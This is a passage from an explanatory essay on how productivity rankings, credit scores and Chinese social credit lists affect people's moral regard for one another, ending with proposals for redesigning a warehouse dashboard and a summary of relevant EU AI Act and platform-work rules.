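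A field experiment with drivers at a transport company was a partial version of such a test. In *The Contingent Effect of Management Practices*, Blader, Gartenberg and Prat (2015) studied what happened when the company publicly posted drivers' performance. Some of its sites had already gone through a program that emphasized teamwork. Performance got worse at those sites after the figures were posted, but improved at the others.

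Drivers who had just heard that they were a team may have resented a public comparison. This is a guess, because the study measured how well they drove, not how they regarded each other. But the result shows that the effect of a posted score can depend on what coworkers already expect of each other. The study could have tested moral regard directly by also asking the drivers whom they would help or defend.

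### Supervisors before software

Researchers would also need to know how supervisors talked about workers before software. A good comparison would use interviews with foremen from factories where someone counted output by hand. The older studies that Cheon and Erickson discuss mostly give the workers' side.

The sociologist Michael Burawoy worked in a factory that paid bonuses for exceeding a quota. Workers called beating the quota "making out" and treated it as a game, and Burawoy became absorbed in it despite believing it served the employer. A colleague told him on his first shift that "no one pushes you around here". Another sociologist, Donald Roy, described machine operators whose break began when one of them stole a banana from a colleague's lunch box and shouted "banana time!" These workers had production targets or monotonous jobs, but they also had each other's company. Neither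 account shows whether the foremen thought of the workers as people.

Seeing workers in terms of their usefulness is older than software. Nineteenth-century employers called factory workers "hands", after the part of them that did the work. In trucking, Marhoefer told Overdrive that small fleets used to belong to people who had broken the same rules as their drivers, and that drivers now answer to office staff who may not know what a fifth wheel is (the coupling that connects a truck to its trailer). He may be remembering the old owners too kindly. Levy said in the same interview that truckers' wages are about half of what they were in 1980. Lower pay gives drivers another reason to feel that nobody values them.

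Software changes how often supervisors meet the people they supervise. Without it, a foreman might have had to walk over to see how many parts someone had finished, and could have noticed a jammed machine or a bandaged wrist. Gent found that managers withdrew from the floor as algorithms took over. In the Amazon warehouses, managers still came over to ask questions, partly because the records often didn't match what workers had been doing. More accurate tracking would spare workers some unfair warnings, but it would also remove one of the few occasions when a manager has to ask a packer what happened and listen to her answer.

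## Credit scores and social credit outside the laboratory

A credit report lists a job applicant's unpaid debts without explaining them. An employer can treat the debts as a sign of bad character or ask the applicant what happened, much as an Amazon manager can ask a packer about a gap in her record. Researchers have studied how employers, lenders and lawmakers make this choice when real jobs, loans and prices depend on it. People already see repaying debt as a duty, so these studies probably overstate how readily anyone would treat a packing rate as a moral matter.

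American lenders judged character long before they used credit scores. *Credit Scoring in the United States* (Kiviat, 2019) describes how agents for the first consumer credit bureaus, in the late 19th century, asked around about people's drinking and gambling. Credit managers in department stores watched how applicants dressed and behaved. When Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, pitched statistical scoring to 50 lenders in the late 1950s, only one responded, partly because credit managers didn't want to stop judging character themselves.

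Kiviat cites research by Moulton, who found that lenders still often look for the story behind a low or middling score and note whether the applicant is polite and on time. Bad numbers, Moulton wrote, "do not look as 'risky' when they are attached to 'good people'". In these cases the lender's opinion of the applicant changes how he interprets the score, much as Amazon managers may clear the records of workers they trust.

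Scores can also change which borrowers a lender finds useful. Since the mid-1990s, lenders have increasingly used them to predict profit as well as default. A credit scoring textbook that Kiviat quotes describes the ideal customer as someone who carries a large balance and misses the odd payment but never defaults, and adds that such customers are often "closest to the cliff's edge". A lender who seeks out these customers has no reason to think badly of them, but he profits from their difficulties. From Rai's experiments, we would expect him to lose concern for them as a result. Kiviat doesn't report whether lenders actually care less about such customers.

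### Employers who want an explanation

About half of American employers check applicants' credit histories at least sometimes. Employers see the credit report but not the score, and no good evidence links the report's contents to behavior at work. For *The art of deciding with data* (2019), Kiviat interviewed 57 hiring professionals about how they use these reports to make decisions.

The interviewees generally believed that credit history reveals something about moral character. Many employers reason that someone who doesn't pay her debts is irresponsible and may be dangerous to have around money. But most of the interviewees thought that people sometimes have bad credit through no fault of their own, and most would hire someone whose debts came from job loss, divorce or illness. A trade group's figures, which Kiviat cites in *An inside view of credit checks in hiring* (2017), suggest that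 this flexibility is common, since 80 percent of employers that use credit reports sometimes hire people with bad credit.

An excuse helped only if the employer heard it and believed it. Some hiring professionals guessed at the story behind the debt from the credit report, and they often called the applicant to ask. An applicant had to know to tell a stranger about, say, a divorce, and then sound sorry enough about the debt. Employers turned some applicants down for not seeming genuine. Kiviat calls this "moral storytelling".

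Hiring professionals also disagreed about what counted as an excuse, often because of their own experiences. Scholars Strategy Network's *How Do Employers Use Credit Reports in Hiring Decisions*, a brief on the same research, describes a woman who called an unpaid Best Buy card frivolous spending and a man who was more open to excusing it, because the applicant might have bought something that didn't work. Interviewees often admitted to a "soft spot" for student debt like their own or their children's. One headhunter approved two applicants whose credit problems came from a divorce and a mistaken foreclosure, but a wealthy superior rejected them both. The headhunter complained that the superior had never learned how hard it can be to keep good credit.

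If supervisors reason in the same way, one who has worked at a jammed machine should be quicker than one who came from an office job to forgive the packer ranked 60th. Kiviat's interviews can't show how large this difference would be, but they suggest that a score's effect on character judgments depends on who reads it.

Some rejections involved no blame. Employers also run credit checks to show regulators, investors and customers that they hired carefully, and to have a paper trail in case an employee later steals. One company overlooked medical debt, but only if the credit report coded it as medical. It rejected an applicant who had charged his medical bills to credit cards and fallen behind. Whoever rejected him may have sympathized completely, so his case is evidence that he was treated worse, but not that anyone thought less of him.

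Kiviat interviewed only employers and didn't observe the applicants. The interviews also included no comparison in which the same employers judged the same people without credit reports. They show how employers interpret a bad record once they have it, but not whether credit checks make employers think worse of applicants overall.

### The fight over insurance prices

Lawmakers have had a similar argument about car insurance. American insurers often charge people with poor credit more, because credit records help predict who will file a claim. Kiviat studied the resistance to this practice in *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019). According to a summary by The Society Pages, policymakers objected when the scores penalized people who, in their view, had done nothing wrong, such as someone whose credit suffered after the death of a spouse or child. Their objection was not that the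 scores were mysterious.

Many states wrote such excuses into law. The *Model Act Regarding Use of Credit Information in Personal Insurance* (2002) is a template for state laws from NCOIL, a national association of state insurance legislators. It has provisions for "extraordinary life circumstances", which NCOIL expanded in 2009. By the Louisiana Department of Insurance's count, twenty-eight states have laws or rules that follow the template. These let insurers use credit-based scores but protect customers whose credit suffered because of events like a medical crisis. The lawmakers were separating people who were to blame for their bad credit from those who were unlucky, as hiring professionals do one applicant at a time.

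When statistics failed to convince policymakers, insurance industry representatives turned to a moral argument, repeatedly saying that credit scores were a sign of personal responsibility, as Kiviat recounts in *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?* (2021). Insurers were already using the scores and made this argument to defend them. An employer under pressure to justify a posted ranking might likewise tell staff that packing rates reflect effort. Coworkers who believed this would have a reason to think less of a slow packer, which the number alone had not given them.

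The same article reports a February 2019 survey of 1,095 American adults, designed to be nationally representative. Respondents rated how fair it would be for lenders and car insurers to use 16 kinds of personal data each, after reading that the companies had found all of it predictive. Sixty-eight percent thought it fair for a lender to use a credit report or score, but only 36 percent thought it fair for a car insurer. Seventy-five percent thought it fair for an insurer to use speeding tickets, compared with 33 percent for a lender.

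Respondents who thought a use was fair usually saw a logical connection between the data and what it was used to predict, such as that someone who doesn't pay the cable bill may not repay a loan. When the connection was more distant, they tended to appeal to character, using words like "reckless", "trustworthy" and "unstable". They argued, for instance, that a person who is responsible about credit is probably a responsible driver too. A judgment of character thus lets people use a record from one part of someone's life to make decisions about another. An employer can give bonuses for fast packing without any view of the packers' characters, but a landlord who used packing rates to choose tenants would probably need one.

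The most common objection was that the data grouped together people who had behaved very differently. Half of respondents thought it fair for insurers to track how sharply people brake and turn, but only about 30 percent thought it fair to track what time they drive. One wrote, "A person might have to work 3rd shift or be a drug dealer". By this standard, a raw packing rate is unfair because it treats a packer whose conveyor stopped the same as one who was chatting.

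This survey measured what people think of companies, which is separate from how they morally regard the people in those companies' files. For example, someone can think it fair for a bank to charge a borrower more and still feel sorry for her.

People's values also affect which kinds of debt contract they support. In *Attitudes to Debt*, Paine, Schoar and Thesmar (2025) asked participants to make decisions about hypothetical debts and separately measured their moral values with a standard questionnaire. Participants with more conservative values were more supportive of basing loan prices on credit scores, setting stricter collateral requirements and treating bankrupt borrowers more toughly. They tended to believe that strict enforcement gives people an incentive to repay, while more liberal participants emphasized insuring borrowers against bad luck. Greater financial literacy didn't weaken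 the connection between values and beliefs.

In *Understanding Views on Debt*, Pablo Rodriguez describes related work with Schoar and Thesmar and offers two explanations. People may adopt economic beliefs that suit their values, or their values may themselves be deep beliefs about how the world works, which they apply to credit as to everything else. Under either explanation, two coworkers could see the same low packing rate and disagree about whether the packer needed pressure or help. But Paine and colleagues didn't ask how participants regarded the debtors, and people can support strict contracts while caring about those who struggle under them.

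### Faces beside credit grades

People who can see a borrower's credit grade might stop relying on appearances. *Trust and Credit* (Duarte, Siegel and Young, 2008) examines whether lenders did so on Prosper, an American website where individuals lend to each other. Borrowers posted the amount they wanted and the highest interest rate they would pay. Lenders could see each borrower's credit grade, debts and delinquencies, and often a photograph, and bid to fund all or part of the loan.

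The researchers analyzed 6,821 loan requests posted between 2006 and early 2008 that included a photograph of at least one person. For each photograph, 25 people on Mechanical Turk rated how trustworthy the borrower looked and estimated the chance that they would repay $100. The sum was small so that the estimate would reflect the borrower's willingness to repay more than their ability to. The raters saw none of the financial information, so a bad credit grade couldn't influence their opinion of a face.

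Requests from the most trustworthy-looking borrowers attracted about five more bids than others, when the average was 21, after the researchers controlled for credit grade, income, attractiveness and many other details. These borrowers could offer an interest rate 1.82 percentage points lower and have the same chance of getting the loan. The researchers estimated that a rate difference of that size changes the chance of funding by only about one percentage point, in a market where 11 percent of requests succeeded.

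In a separate sample of 3,291 loans, borrowers who looked more trustworthy defaulted less often, even after the researchers took credit grades into account. The photographs therefore contained information that the grades had missed. Duarte and colleagues can't tell what that information was, but suggest that people with a lot to lose may show it in how they dress. Lenders who judged character from faces were relying on thin evidence, but they weren't simply making a mistake.

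Ravina's (2007) *Love & Loans*, an earlier study of the same site, found that borrowers of above-average appearance were 1.41 percentage points more likely to get a loan, and found no effect of looking trustworthy. Duarte and colleagues found that attractiveness made no difference once they controlled for trustworthiness. They attribute the disagreement to the size of Ravina's sample, which was 762 requests with photographs. In both studies, appearance mattered to lenders even though they could see the credit grade.

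This counts against the most optimistic claim that scores displace prejudice. Black adults appeared in the photographs for 23 percent of the loan requests but only 14 percent of the loans. The researchers caution that this gap alone doesn't prove discrimination, because default rates may differ between groups. Every request had a grade, so the data can't show whether lenders would have relied on appearances even more without one.

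Lenders also responded to stories. *Tell Me a Story*, an article from Rice University, describes research by Herzenstein, Sonenshein and Dholakia on the optional text that Prosper borrowers wrote about themselves. Borrowers who called themselves trustworthy or successful were more likely to get loans and paid lower interest, though nobody could verify what they wrote. Lenders often funded people who described economic hardship, and those borrowers were less likely to repay.

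Lenders may have felt sympathy for people in hardship, or thought that the bad period was over and the risk was low. If they expected to be repaid, their loans show trust but not necessarily concern. Either way, an account of bad luck could persuade people to lend their own money to a stranger whose credit record they could see, and some of these lenders lost money.

### Couples with similar scores

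Credit scores also predict who moves in together and who splits up. *Credit Scores and Committed Relationships* (Dokko, Li and Hayes, 2015) used anonymous credit records covering about 12 million Americans at a time. The records don't identify couples, so the researchers inferred them from addresses. They counted two people as a couple if both were aged 20 to 55, were no more than 12 years apart, and had lived separately for two years before moving to the same address with nobody else and staying for at least another year. They found 49,363 couples.

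Partners' credit scores at the start of the relationship correlated at about 0.6, where 1 would be a perfect match. Their scores differed by 69 points on average, compared with about 150 for people paired at random. Adjusting for age and for the racial makeup, education and income of each person's neighborhood reduced the correlation only to 0.5.

| Difference in credit score | Associated difference in odds |
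|---|---|
| A single person's score is 109 points higher | 14% higher odds of starting a relationship within a year |
| A couple's average score is 93 points higher | 30% lower odds of separating in the second year |
| The gap between partners is 66 points wider | 24% higher odds of separating in the second year |

These correlations don't show that people choose or leave partners because of their credit scores. The researchers say they can't tell whether people ask about credit scores while dating or choose partners by other traits associated with good credit. Most people probably can't look up a new partner's score, though they can notice whether the partner pays the rent and keeps appointments.

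Dokko and colleagues suggest that scores reveal a general trustworthiness that also helps people keep relationships together. As support, they report that counties with higher average scores are also more trustworthy according to surveys, but a county average is weak evidence about any one resident. In the abstract of a later version, Li, Dokko and Hayes (2024) mention only "possible behavioral traits" that scores may reflect.

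Money problems account for some of the separations. Couples in which someone filed for bankruptcy during the first two years had nearly 50 percent higher odds of separating in the next two years. Financial stress can wear down a relationship without either partner deciding that the other is a bad person. The gap between partners' scores still predicted separation after the researchers controlled for financial distress, shared accounts and new borrowing, so they think scores reflect more than money problems.

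Scores also change with circumstances. Among couples who stayed together for four years, the average gap between partners' scores fell from 55 points to 22, mainly because the lower score rose. In over a third of these couples, the partner who started with the lower score ended up with the higher one. An employer or landlord who treats an applicant's score as a fixed fact about her character may partly be judging whom she lives with.

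### Chinese social credit in 2026

China's social credit system still has no single national score for individuals in 2026, according to the consultancy MS Advisory, and current policy focuses on companies. *Global AI Ethics* (2019) described "social credit system" as a blanket term for efforts to enforce existing laws. The government published a draft national social credit law in November 2022 but had not enacted it by January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*.

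| Type of record | Who is on it | Typical consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Court blacklist | People and companies that defy court judgments, often over debts | Limits on travel, jobs and financial services |
| Regulators' blacklists | Serious violators in a particular industry | Restrictions that vary by industry |
| City scores | Residents of places that run a pilot | Mostly small rewards, usually for people who choose to take part |
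| Public evaluations of companies | Businesses | Easier or harder access to finance |
| Commercial scores | Customers of a private platform | Perks such as waived deposits |

The court blacklist has the most serious consequences for ordinary people. The number of individuals on it fell in 2024 for the first time in a decade, according to Supreme People's Court figures cited by Beijing Review. But industry blacklists are expanding in areas such as real estate and energy, and central guidelines from March 2025 set out 23 measures, according to Interesse's *China's Social Credit System Raises Stakes for Dishonest Businesses*. Caixin reports in *China to Blacklist Severe Financial Violators for Three Years* that the financial regulator issued rules in July 2026, due to take effect in October, that blacklist severe violators for three years.

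Much of this isn't algorithmic scoring. MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021* called the system the least digitized of the country's technology-driven monitoring projects and noted that it relied heavily on human investigations, reports and decisions. A court decides to put a person on the court list, and the list doesn't rank her against anyone. Commercial scores such as Alibaba's Sesame Credit are closer to an American credit score, but they are separate from the official system.

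The court list is also closer to a verdict on character than a credit score is. Under the court's rules, it is mainly for debtors who can pay but refuse. A neighbor who trusts the courts could therefore conclude that a listed debtor doesn't have the usual excuses, such as illness or a failed business. Some courts have helped neighbors find out who is on the list. In January 2019 *China Daily* reported that the high court of Hebei province had launched a program inside the messaging app WeChat that alerted users to defaulters within 500 meters.

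### Approval of the system and regard for people on its lists

Surveys have found strong support for social credit in China. The political scientist Genia Kostka surveyed 2,209 Chinese internet users online in early 2018. Eighty percent approved of social credit systems, 1 percent disapproved, and the rest were neutral. Approval was highest among older, wealthier, better-educated and urban respondents. Some respondents may have been reluctant to criticize a government policy, and both the policies and people's experience of them have changed since 2018.

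Support for the social credit system may also depend on what people have heard about it. In 2022 Xu Xu, Kostka and Xun Cao reported an experiment with 750 Chinese college students. Learning that the system could be used for political repression reduced students' support, while reading about its role in keeping social order didn't increase it.

These figures measure approval, which people can give without having met anyone the system has punished. They don't measure how people treat someone on a blacklist. A woman whose parents lost their savings to a dishonest builder might approve of the court list and still lend her brother-in-law money when his name appears on it. Her neighbor might think the system unjust but refuse to do business with him.

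There seem to be no field studies of how neighbors, employers or partners treat listed people. Such studies would be hard to do well because a person on the court list has usually also failed to pay somebody, and the people around him may already think less of him for that. An employer who turns him down may just need someone who can travel. A researcher could avoid some of these problems by interviewing neighbors who already know about a debt, shortly before and shortly after the court publishes the debtor's name. If they become less willing to help him or invite him to dinner, the listing itself has probably changed their regard for him. Interviewing them again after he pays and the court removes his name would show whether their regard recovers.

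### Real stakes and the story behind a number

The people in the credit studies had more at risk than players in a laboratory game. Prosper lenders could lose their own money, and a hiring professional might have to answer for an employee who stole. Many were still willing to excuse a bad record. Genevsky's participants punished partners for having a C, but they could not ask how their partners had got it.

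Fourcade and Healy predict that a low score will look deserved even when bad luck caused it. This is too strong as a general rule, because hiring professionals and lawmakers often discounted bad credit that came from illness or a death in the family. But the applicant with hospital bills on his credit cards had as good an excuse as anyone, and it didn't help him. The prediction holds up better when nobody hears the explanation, or when the listener has never had a similar problem.

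A packer may find it harder to explain herself than a job applicant does. The applicant has to convince one or two people, who may call her to ask. All 62 of the packer's coworkers can see her ranking on the warehouse wall, but she can tell only a few of them about the jammed machine.

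## How scoring systems could be designed

An employer could show the fault log next to the rate of the packer ranked 60th, or take the ranking off the wall, so that she doesn't have to explain herself to 62 coworkers. Companies have made such changes, usually to protect privacy or to stop people from gaming the figures. But nobody seems to have measured whether redesigning a productivity score changed how coworkers regard each other, so most design advice is inferred from studies of slightly different questions.

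### Who sees a score

Hiding individual scores from coworkers should help low scorers most, since coworkers can't hold a rank against someone if they don't know it. Genevsky tested visibility directly in 2025 and found that strangers gave less to partners with a low grade once they could see the grade. The benefit for packers is only inferred, and it is probably smaller among people who have worked side by side for years and already know who is slow.

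Hiding scores from coworkers does not change how managers perceive workers. The process assistant Cheon and Erickson interviewed for their 2025 study stopped thinking of pickers as people while she was calculating their rates, and she would have needed those rates even if the pickers could not see them.

Secrecy also hurts workers, who need comparisons to notice unfair treatment. In the Minecraft experiment that Dong and colleagues published in 2025, workers under an AI manager could not easily find out that human managers paid more. A compromise is to show each worker her own score and an anonymous distribution of everyone else's.

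In 2020, Microsoft removed employees' names from its Productivity Score, which measured how much an organization used Microsoft 365, the suite that includes Outlook and Teams. A preview version had listed employees by name, with what each had done over 28 days. According to ITPro's *Microsoft anonymises Productivity Score feature after privacy backlash*, Wolfie Christl of Cracked Labs, a research institute in Vienna, objected that managers could look up, for example, on how many days someone had sent emails. Microsoft (2020) deleted the feature after about a week of criticism.

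The company kept a single score from 0 to 800 for the whole organization, with up to 100 points for each of eight categories. It began reporting five of these, including meetings and teamwork, only for the organization as a whole. For the other three, such as network connectivity, it still identified devices so that IT staff could repair them. A device usually has one owner, but a slow laptop is poor evidence about its owner's character.

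Microsoft gave privacy as the reason for the change and said it had never designed the product to score individuals. It doesn't report whether managers who had seen the names thought differently of their staff. The change was easier for Microsoft than it would be for a warehouse. An IT department can encourage people to use Teams without knowing who avoids it, but an employer that pays bonuses for speed has to keep individual records.

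### Individual or team figures

Giving a team one score hides who was slow, which should reduce blame, but this too is an inference and could fail. In a team of four, everyone knows who was slow without being told. If the team shares a bonus, a slow member costs the others money, which gives them a selfish reason to resent her. A supervisor who watches only the total may also forget about everyone on the team, as the process assistant did.

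The closest field evidence is the 2015 trucking experiment by Blader and colleagues, in which posting individual drivers' figures worsened performance at sites that had been through a teamwork program. Individual rankings may therefore conflict with an employer's appeals to team spirit. But the experiment didn't test whether posting team figures would work better.

### One number or several

Showing several qualities as numbers should stop speed from dominating an observer's opinion of a worker. In 2024 experiments by Chang and colleagues, when only one of two qualities was shown as a number, people gave it extra weight. This bias disappeared when both were shown as numbers. The experiments involved choices such as whom to promote, and whether the effect extends to judgments of character or concern for a worker's welfare is untested.

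If a system that scores packers on speed adds a second score, accuracy is a safer choice than helpfulness. Once helping a colleague earns points, observers may think a packer helped to get the points, as Tirole's 2020 model predicts. A supervisor could describe the help in words instead, but the speed score might then outweigh the description.

People also tend to combine several scores into one. Microsoft added up its eight categories, and a busy supervisor can do something similar in his head. The Rotterdam School of Management bases a warning against single scores on Genevsky's research. The warning is reasonable, but the experiments don't test it because Genevsky never compared one grade with several.

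### Rank or threshold

Scoring people against a fixed threshold should give fewer of them a bad label than ranking them, because everybody can pass a threshold, while a ranking always puts somebody last, however fast everyone works. The few who fail might look worse, though, because failure would be unusual. No study has compared how the two formats affect moral regard.

A threshold can also make a score a poor measure of merit. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied a medical-device company in China that required about 5,000 employees outside production to send at least 200 queries a month to its internal AI assistant. The company warned employees the first time they missed the target, and repeat offenders faced a fine of about 2 percent of average monthly pay.

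The researchers had the text of every query. Under the 200-query target, 31 percent of queries were personal, off-task, or repeats of something the same employee had asked that month. Among employees who used the assistant, 12 percent sent exactly 200 queries and 5 percent sent more than 220. Use also surged in the last days of the month. Some repeated queries may have been honest attempts to get a better answer, but that wouldn't explain why so many people stopped at exactly 200.

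A manager who treated the query count as a measure of diligence would have misjudged people. At the average rate of waste, an employee who sent 200 queries had sent about 138 useful ones. A colleague who sent 150 queries, all of them useful, would have received a warning despite sending more useful queries.

After complaints that the target was too demanding, headquarters cut it to 100. Branches adopted the change at different times, so Gong and colleagues could compare employees under the two targets in the same month. The lower target reduced use by about 29 queries per employee per month, about 26 of which were repeated or off-task. A quarter of users went more than 10 percent past the new target, compared with a twentieth under the old one, which made it easier to tell from the count who used the assistant by choice.

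Monthly sales rose by 7 percent among the sales staff, the only employees whose individual results the researchers could see. These staff worked in just eight branches, and the researchers can't tell whether they sold more because they wasted less time or used the AI better. The study didn't ask what employees thought of each other, so it shows only that a score can give observers bad information.

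For packers, the threshold should probably be low enough that missing it indicates a real problem. Another option is to let workers choose their own goals. Granulo and colleagues, writing for the TUM School of Management, report that employees at the appliance maker Haier set their own goals above a minimum that an algorithm determines. A worker who misses a goal she chose herself hasn't necessarily let anyone down, although coworkers who can see each other's goals may start comparing goals instead of scores.

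### Causes and context

A scoring system that shows why a worker's rate is low should protect her reputation when the cause was outside her control. The hiring professionals in Kiviat's 2019 study often excused applicants' debts that came from illness or divorce, and Celniker's 2023 experiments suggest that people would think well of a slow packer if they knew she was trying hard. Neither researcher tested a productivity dashboard.

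The source of the explanation matters too. Job applicants had to tell their stories to strangers and sound sincere. A packer doesn't have to do that if a log automatically records that the conveyor stopped. The log can't record that she slept badly because her child was ill, and most workers wouldn't want that on a screen.

Showing excuses could also harm people who have none on record. If the screen marks some low rates with "machine fault", observers may assume that every unmarked low rate was a choice. The logs will never be complete, so a safer design would correct the rate before anyone sees it.

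### How long a score lasts

If old scores expire, a worker who improves should be able to recover her reputation, although observers can remember a bad score long after the software deletes it. The Rotterdam School of Management recommends giving people "real paths to redemption", but Genevsky's participants couldn't change their grades, so the experiments don't show whether such paths work.

A short record, however, gives more weight to bad luck. Suppose a packer usually packs 250 boxes an hour, but a faulty machine holds her to 200 for one week. A weekly figure drops to 200 and recovers fully the next week. A four-week average drops to 237.5 and stays there for four weeks. A yearly average drops only to about 249 but stays there for a year. A four-week average that leaves out time lost to machine faults seems a reasonable compromise, though nobody has tested which period is fairest to workers'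 reputations.

### The conflict over transparency

Calls for transparency in scoring can mean that people should understand how a score works or that they should see each other's scores. The 2024 Munich experiment by Loefflad and colleagues varied mainly the first kind of transparency, since players in both scored conditions could look up their partners' letter scores.

Understanding the score raised trust overall, but it also nearly doubled the estimated penalty for having a C. Most players benefited because they kept their A, while the few who did not were treated more harshly. Senders also treated partners with the same standing much more alike when the score was transparent, so a player with a low letter was less likely to meet someone lenient.

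A designer might not hear about this harm. In the opaque condition, players who had been penalized for their standing thought the system less just and less legitimate, but there was no such link in the transparent condition. Low scorers in the transparent condition may have accepted that they deserved the penalty, and in this game they usually had kept other people's money. But a slow packer who has done nothing wrong might also accept a penalty without complaint if everyone around her understood and trusted the score.

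Employers could tell each packer exactly how the software calculates her rate and let her challenge mistakes, but show the rate only to her and her supervisor. This should keep coworkers from penalizing her while letting her improve. It would probably also lose some of the gain in trust, because players in the Munich experiment could trust a stranger more after looking up a good record. The experiment did not test this arrangement, so the size of the loss is unknown.

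### Evaluation by software or by people

Using software only to schedule work, and not to evaluate it, should protect workers' willingness to help each other. In scenarios that Granulo and colleagues tested in 2024, people were less motivated to help colleagues when an algorithm evaluated their performance, but not when it planned their work. Those workplaces were imagined, and in real ones the two tasks overlap. For example, software that assigns a warehouse picker a long route also lowers her pick rate, even if a human evaluates her.

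Human review should help workers whose records are wrong, but it is less likely to make workers more helpful. Granulo's team found that people were still less helpful when human managers used algorithms to evaluate them. Review by a manager also brings back favoritism. One Amazon worker thought a manager had accepted his explanation for a gap in his record because of his good relationship with management. Having someone outside the team review disputed records might reduce favoritism, but that person would know less about the work.

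Telling workers who makes the final decision may matter too. The TUM School of Management article cites IBM, which tells employees that algorithms only recommend pay and that managers can overrule them. The article also advises employers to involve workers in decisions about algorithmic management, which the researchers expect to preserve helpfulness and make workers feel less like objects. It reports no measurements of how either practice affects the way workers treat each other.

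The evidence for increasing contact among workers is somewhat better. In Granulo's survey, algorithmic management had less effect on helpfulness where workers regularly socialized, and the researchers suggest shared break rooms, rotating teams and social events. The survey can't show that contact was the cause, since friendly workplaces may differ in other ways. But contact has a plausible advantage over any change to the screen, because it gives coworkers something besides the score to judge each other by.

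### Photographs and personal details

If numbers make workers seem anonymous, an employer might try to restore concern for them by adding photographs or short biographies. The idea resembles the identifiable victim effect, the claim that people give more to help one specific person than victims described by statistics.

In *Sympathy and Callousness*, a well-known 2007 paper by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, participants received $5 and could donate some of it to Save the Children. In one experiment, they gave an average of $2.38 after reading about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, $1.14 after reading statistics about hunger in Africa, and $1.43 after reading both. The last result is the most relevant to dashboards, which would always show a face beside a number.

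The effect has not held up well. In a 2016 meta-analysis of 41 results, Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and giving more. Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalyzed that literature in 2023 and found signs that journals had favored positive results. They also repeated two of the 2007 experiments and found no effect, though this isn't decisive because they used hypothetical donations, while Small's participants gave up real money. Another team failed to replicate a 2005 experiment by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov in which people offered more for a single identified victim than for a group.

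In Rai's 2017 experiments, by contrast, people were less willing to hurt a man for money if they had read a few personal details about him. Holzmeister and colleagues replicated this result in 2024. But those details included his ambitions and insecurities, which is much more than a photograph provides, and the details made no detectable difference when people saw the harm as punishment.

Identifying a person may increase blame. In a 2005 study, *The Devil You Know*, Small and Loewenstein found that people punished an identified wrongdoer more than an unidentified one, even when the identification revealed nothing about him. If coworkers think a packer is lazy, showing her photo next to her packing rate could make them blame her more. Photographs also bring back the snap judgments that individual records were supposed to replace. Duarte and colleagues found that lenders on Prosper favored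 trustworthy-looking borrowers even though they could see credit grades.

A photograph is therefore a poor remedy for a harmful ranking. Details relevant to the work, such as a wrist injury, might help a packer more. But they are private, and she should decide whether to share them.

### Redesigning a dashboard for 63 packers

Suppose a screen in a packing room ranks all 63 packers by name, using boxes per hour, and updates throughout the shift. One packer near the bottom has packed 1,500 boxes in 7.5 hours, or 200 an hour. Her machine was jammed for 1.5 of those hours, so she packed 250 an hour when she could work.

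If a packer's machine jams, a redesigned system would leave that time out of her rate before anyone sees it. The wall screen would show how many orders the room still has to pack and which stations need repairs. That would draw coworkers' attention to her machine, and one might come over to help.

The packer would see her own corrected rate and the anonymous range for people at similar stations. Her supervisor would see her name only if her four-week average fell below a fixed minimum, say 220 boxes an hour. He might have given her a warning based on the raw figure of 200, but the corrected figure would give him no reason to.

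If the packer fell below the minimum, her supervisor would have to ask her what had happened before recording a judgment. In the Amazon warehouses, such conversations were one of the few occasions when a manager had to listen to a packer, though employers often want software to make them unnecessary. If six packers a week fell below the minimum and each conversation took 15 minutes, the supervisor would spend an hour and a half on them.

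| Change | Likely gain for moral regard | What the employer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Room total replaces named ranking | Coworkers have no rank to hold against anyone | Competition for the top places, and public credit for fast packers |
| Software leaves out machine faults | Fewer people look lazy because of bad equipment | A simple figure that nobody can argue with |
| Fixed minimum replaces rank | Nobody has to come last | Pressure on packers who are safely above the minimum |
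| Four-week record | A bad spell stops counting against a packer | Evidence of long-term decline |
| Supervisor must ask first | He hears about injuries and faults | Supervisors' time |
| Packers rotate between stations | They learn how hard the awkward boxes are | Some speed from specialization |

These losses could be substantial. At the trucking company's other sites, where there had been no teamwork program, posting drivers' figures improved their performance. Some packers enjoy competing, and the one in 8th place may be sorry to lose the only public recognition her job offers. A minimum also encourages people to stop just above it, as the employees with exactly 200 queries did. If packers can report faults, some will report faults that never happened, so the correction should use the machine's log wherever possible.

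The employer could also lose less than it expects. Packers who no longer fear a posted rate might spend more time training newcomers, which would raise output later without showing up in their own figures. Gong's company got higher sales from relaxing a quota, but that quota was for using AI, while a minimum for packing boxes applies to the work itself.

The redesign would do least to make supervisors care about packers. A supervisor under pressure to clear the day's orders could still keep somebody on the hardest station for ten hours, and a screen that shows only the room's total might encourage it. The scheduling software could limit how long anyone works at that station, which would protect packers even when nobody was thinking about them.

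An employer with several warehouses could test the redesign by introducing the new screen at different times in randomly chosen sites. Before and after each change, it could count how often packers help at each other's stations and ask them how much a coworker's injury would matter to them. Comparing output over the same period would show how much, if at all, the redesign reduces it.

### What European law restricts

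The European Union's AI Act bans some social scoring, but the ban would rarely affect a ranking of packers. It applies only if an AI system evaluates people over time, based on their social behavior or personal characteristics, and the resulting score leads to worse treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or in an unrelated context.

The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, count performance at work as a personal characteristic. One of their examples of a banned practice is a welfare agency that uses data such as workplace performance to predict benefit fraud. But the guidelines state that "specific employee evaluations" are not prohibited as such if they are lawful. An employer that uses packing rates to decide packing bonuses would normally be permitted to do so. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes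 in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding.

According to the European Commission, the ban can still apply when a human is involved, if the AI's output plays a sufficiently important role in the score. But software that only divides boxes by hours may not count as AI under the Act, because the definition requires a system to infer how to produce its output.

The ban has applied since February 2, 2025. Stricter duties for "high-risk" AI, which includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers, were due to follow in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved them to December 2, 2027 (Council of the EU, official text, 2026). The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). As of December 2026, European employers therefore don't yet have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements for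 these systems, such as telling workers about them in advance.

Workers for ride-hailing, delivery and similar apps get more specific protection from the European Union's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by December 2, 2026. Hungary had not begun when CMS's *From gig to guarantee* appeared. The directive covers several of the design choices:

- Platforms may not process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations.
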